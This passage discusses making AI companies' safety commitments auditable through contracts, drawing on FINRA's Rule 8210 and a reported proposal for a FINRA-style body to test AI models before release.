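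The retention period is the cheapest part and probably the most valuable, since no later power can recover deleted records. The right to audit has to cover past releases, or the company could keep every record and show the auditor only this year's. The contract should also specify a remedy for breach, because the university would have lost no money and a court might award it almost nothing in damages. The parties can agree on a fixed sum, though a court may refuse to enforce one that it sees as a punishment. Alternatively, they can let an arbitrator order the company to produce the records.

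American finance already has a duty to cooperate that continues after people leave their jobs. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that oversees brokerage firms. Its Rule 8210 requires the firms and their registered staff to hand over records and testify, and the duty generally lasts for two years after someone leaves the industry. FINRA has no subpoena power, but it can bar a person who refuses from working for any member firm.

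In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an oversight body, modelled partly on FINRA, that would test AI models before release. Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* (2026) reports that the tests could be voluntary at first and might later become a condition of releasing a model in the United States. If the body also copied FINRA's Rule 8210, it could question the people who approved earlier releases, and a company that resigned from it could eventually lose access to the American market.

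A single company can achieve part of this by requiring former staff, through their employment contracts, to cooperate with the auditor. The company's lawyers should not be in the room, and the duty should not be to cooperate with the company, which could use it to coach them. The duty should also be limited, perhaps to three paid days a year for two years. A new clause cannot bind people who have already left, so for the promises of 2023 and 2024 the company can only offer them waivers and ask them to cooperate.

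The signatories of the White House Accord agreed to hire their external auditors by 31 December 2026. Without any new law, those contracts could include retention periods, access to past releases and a right to publish.
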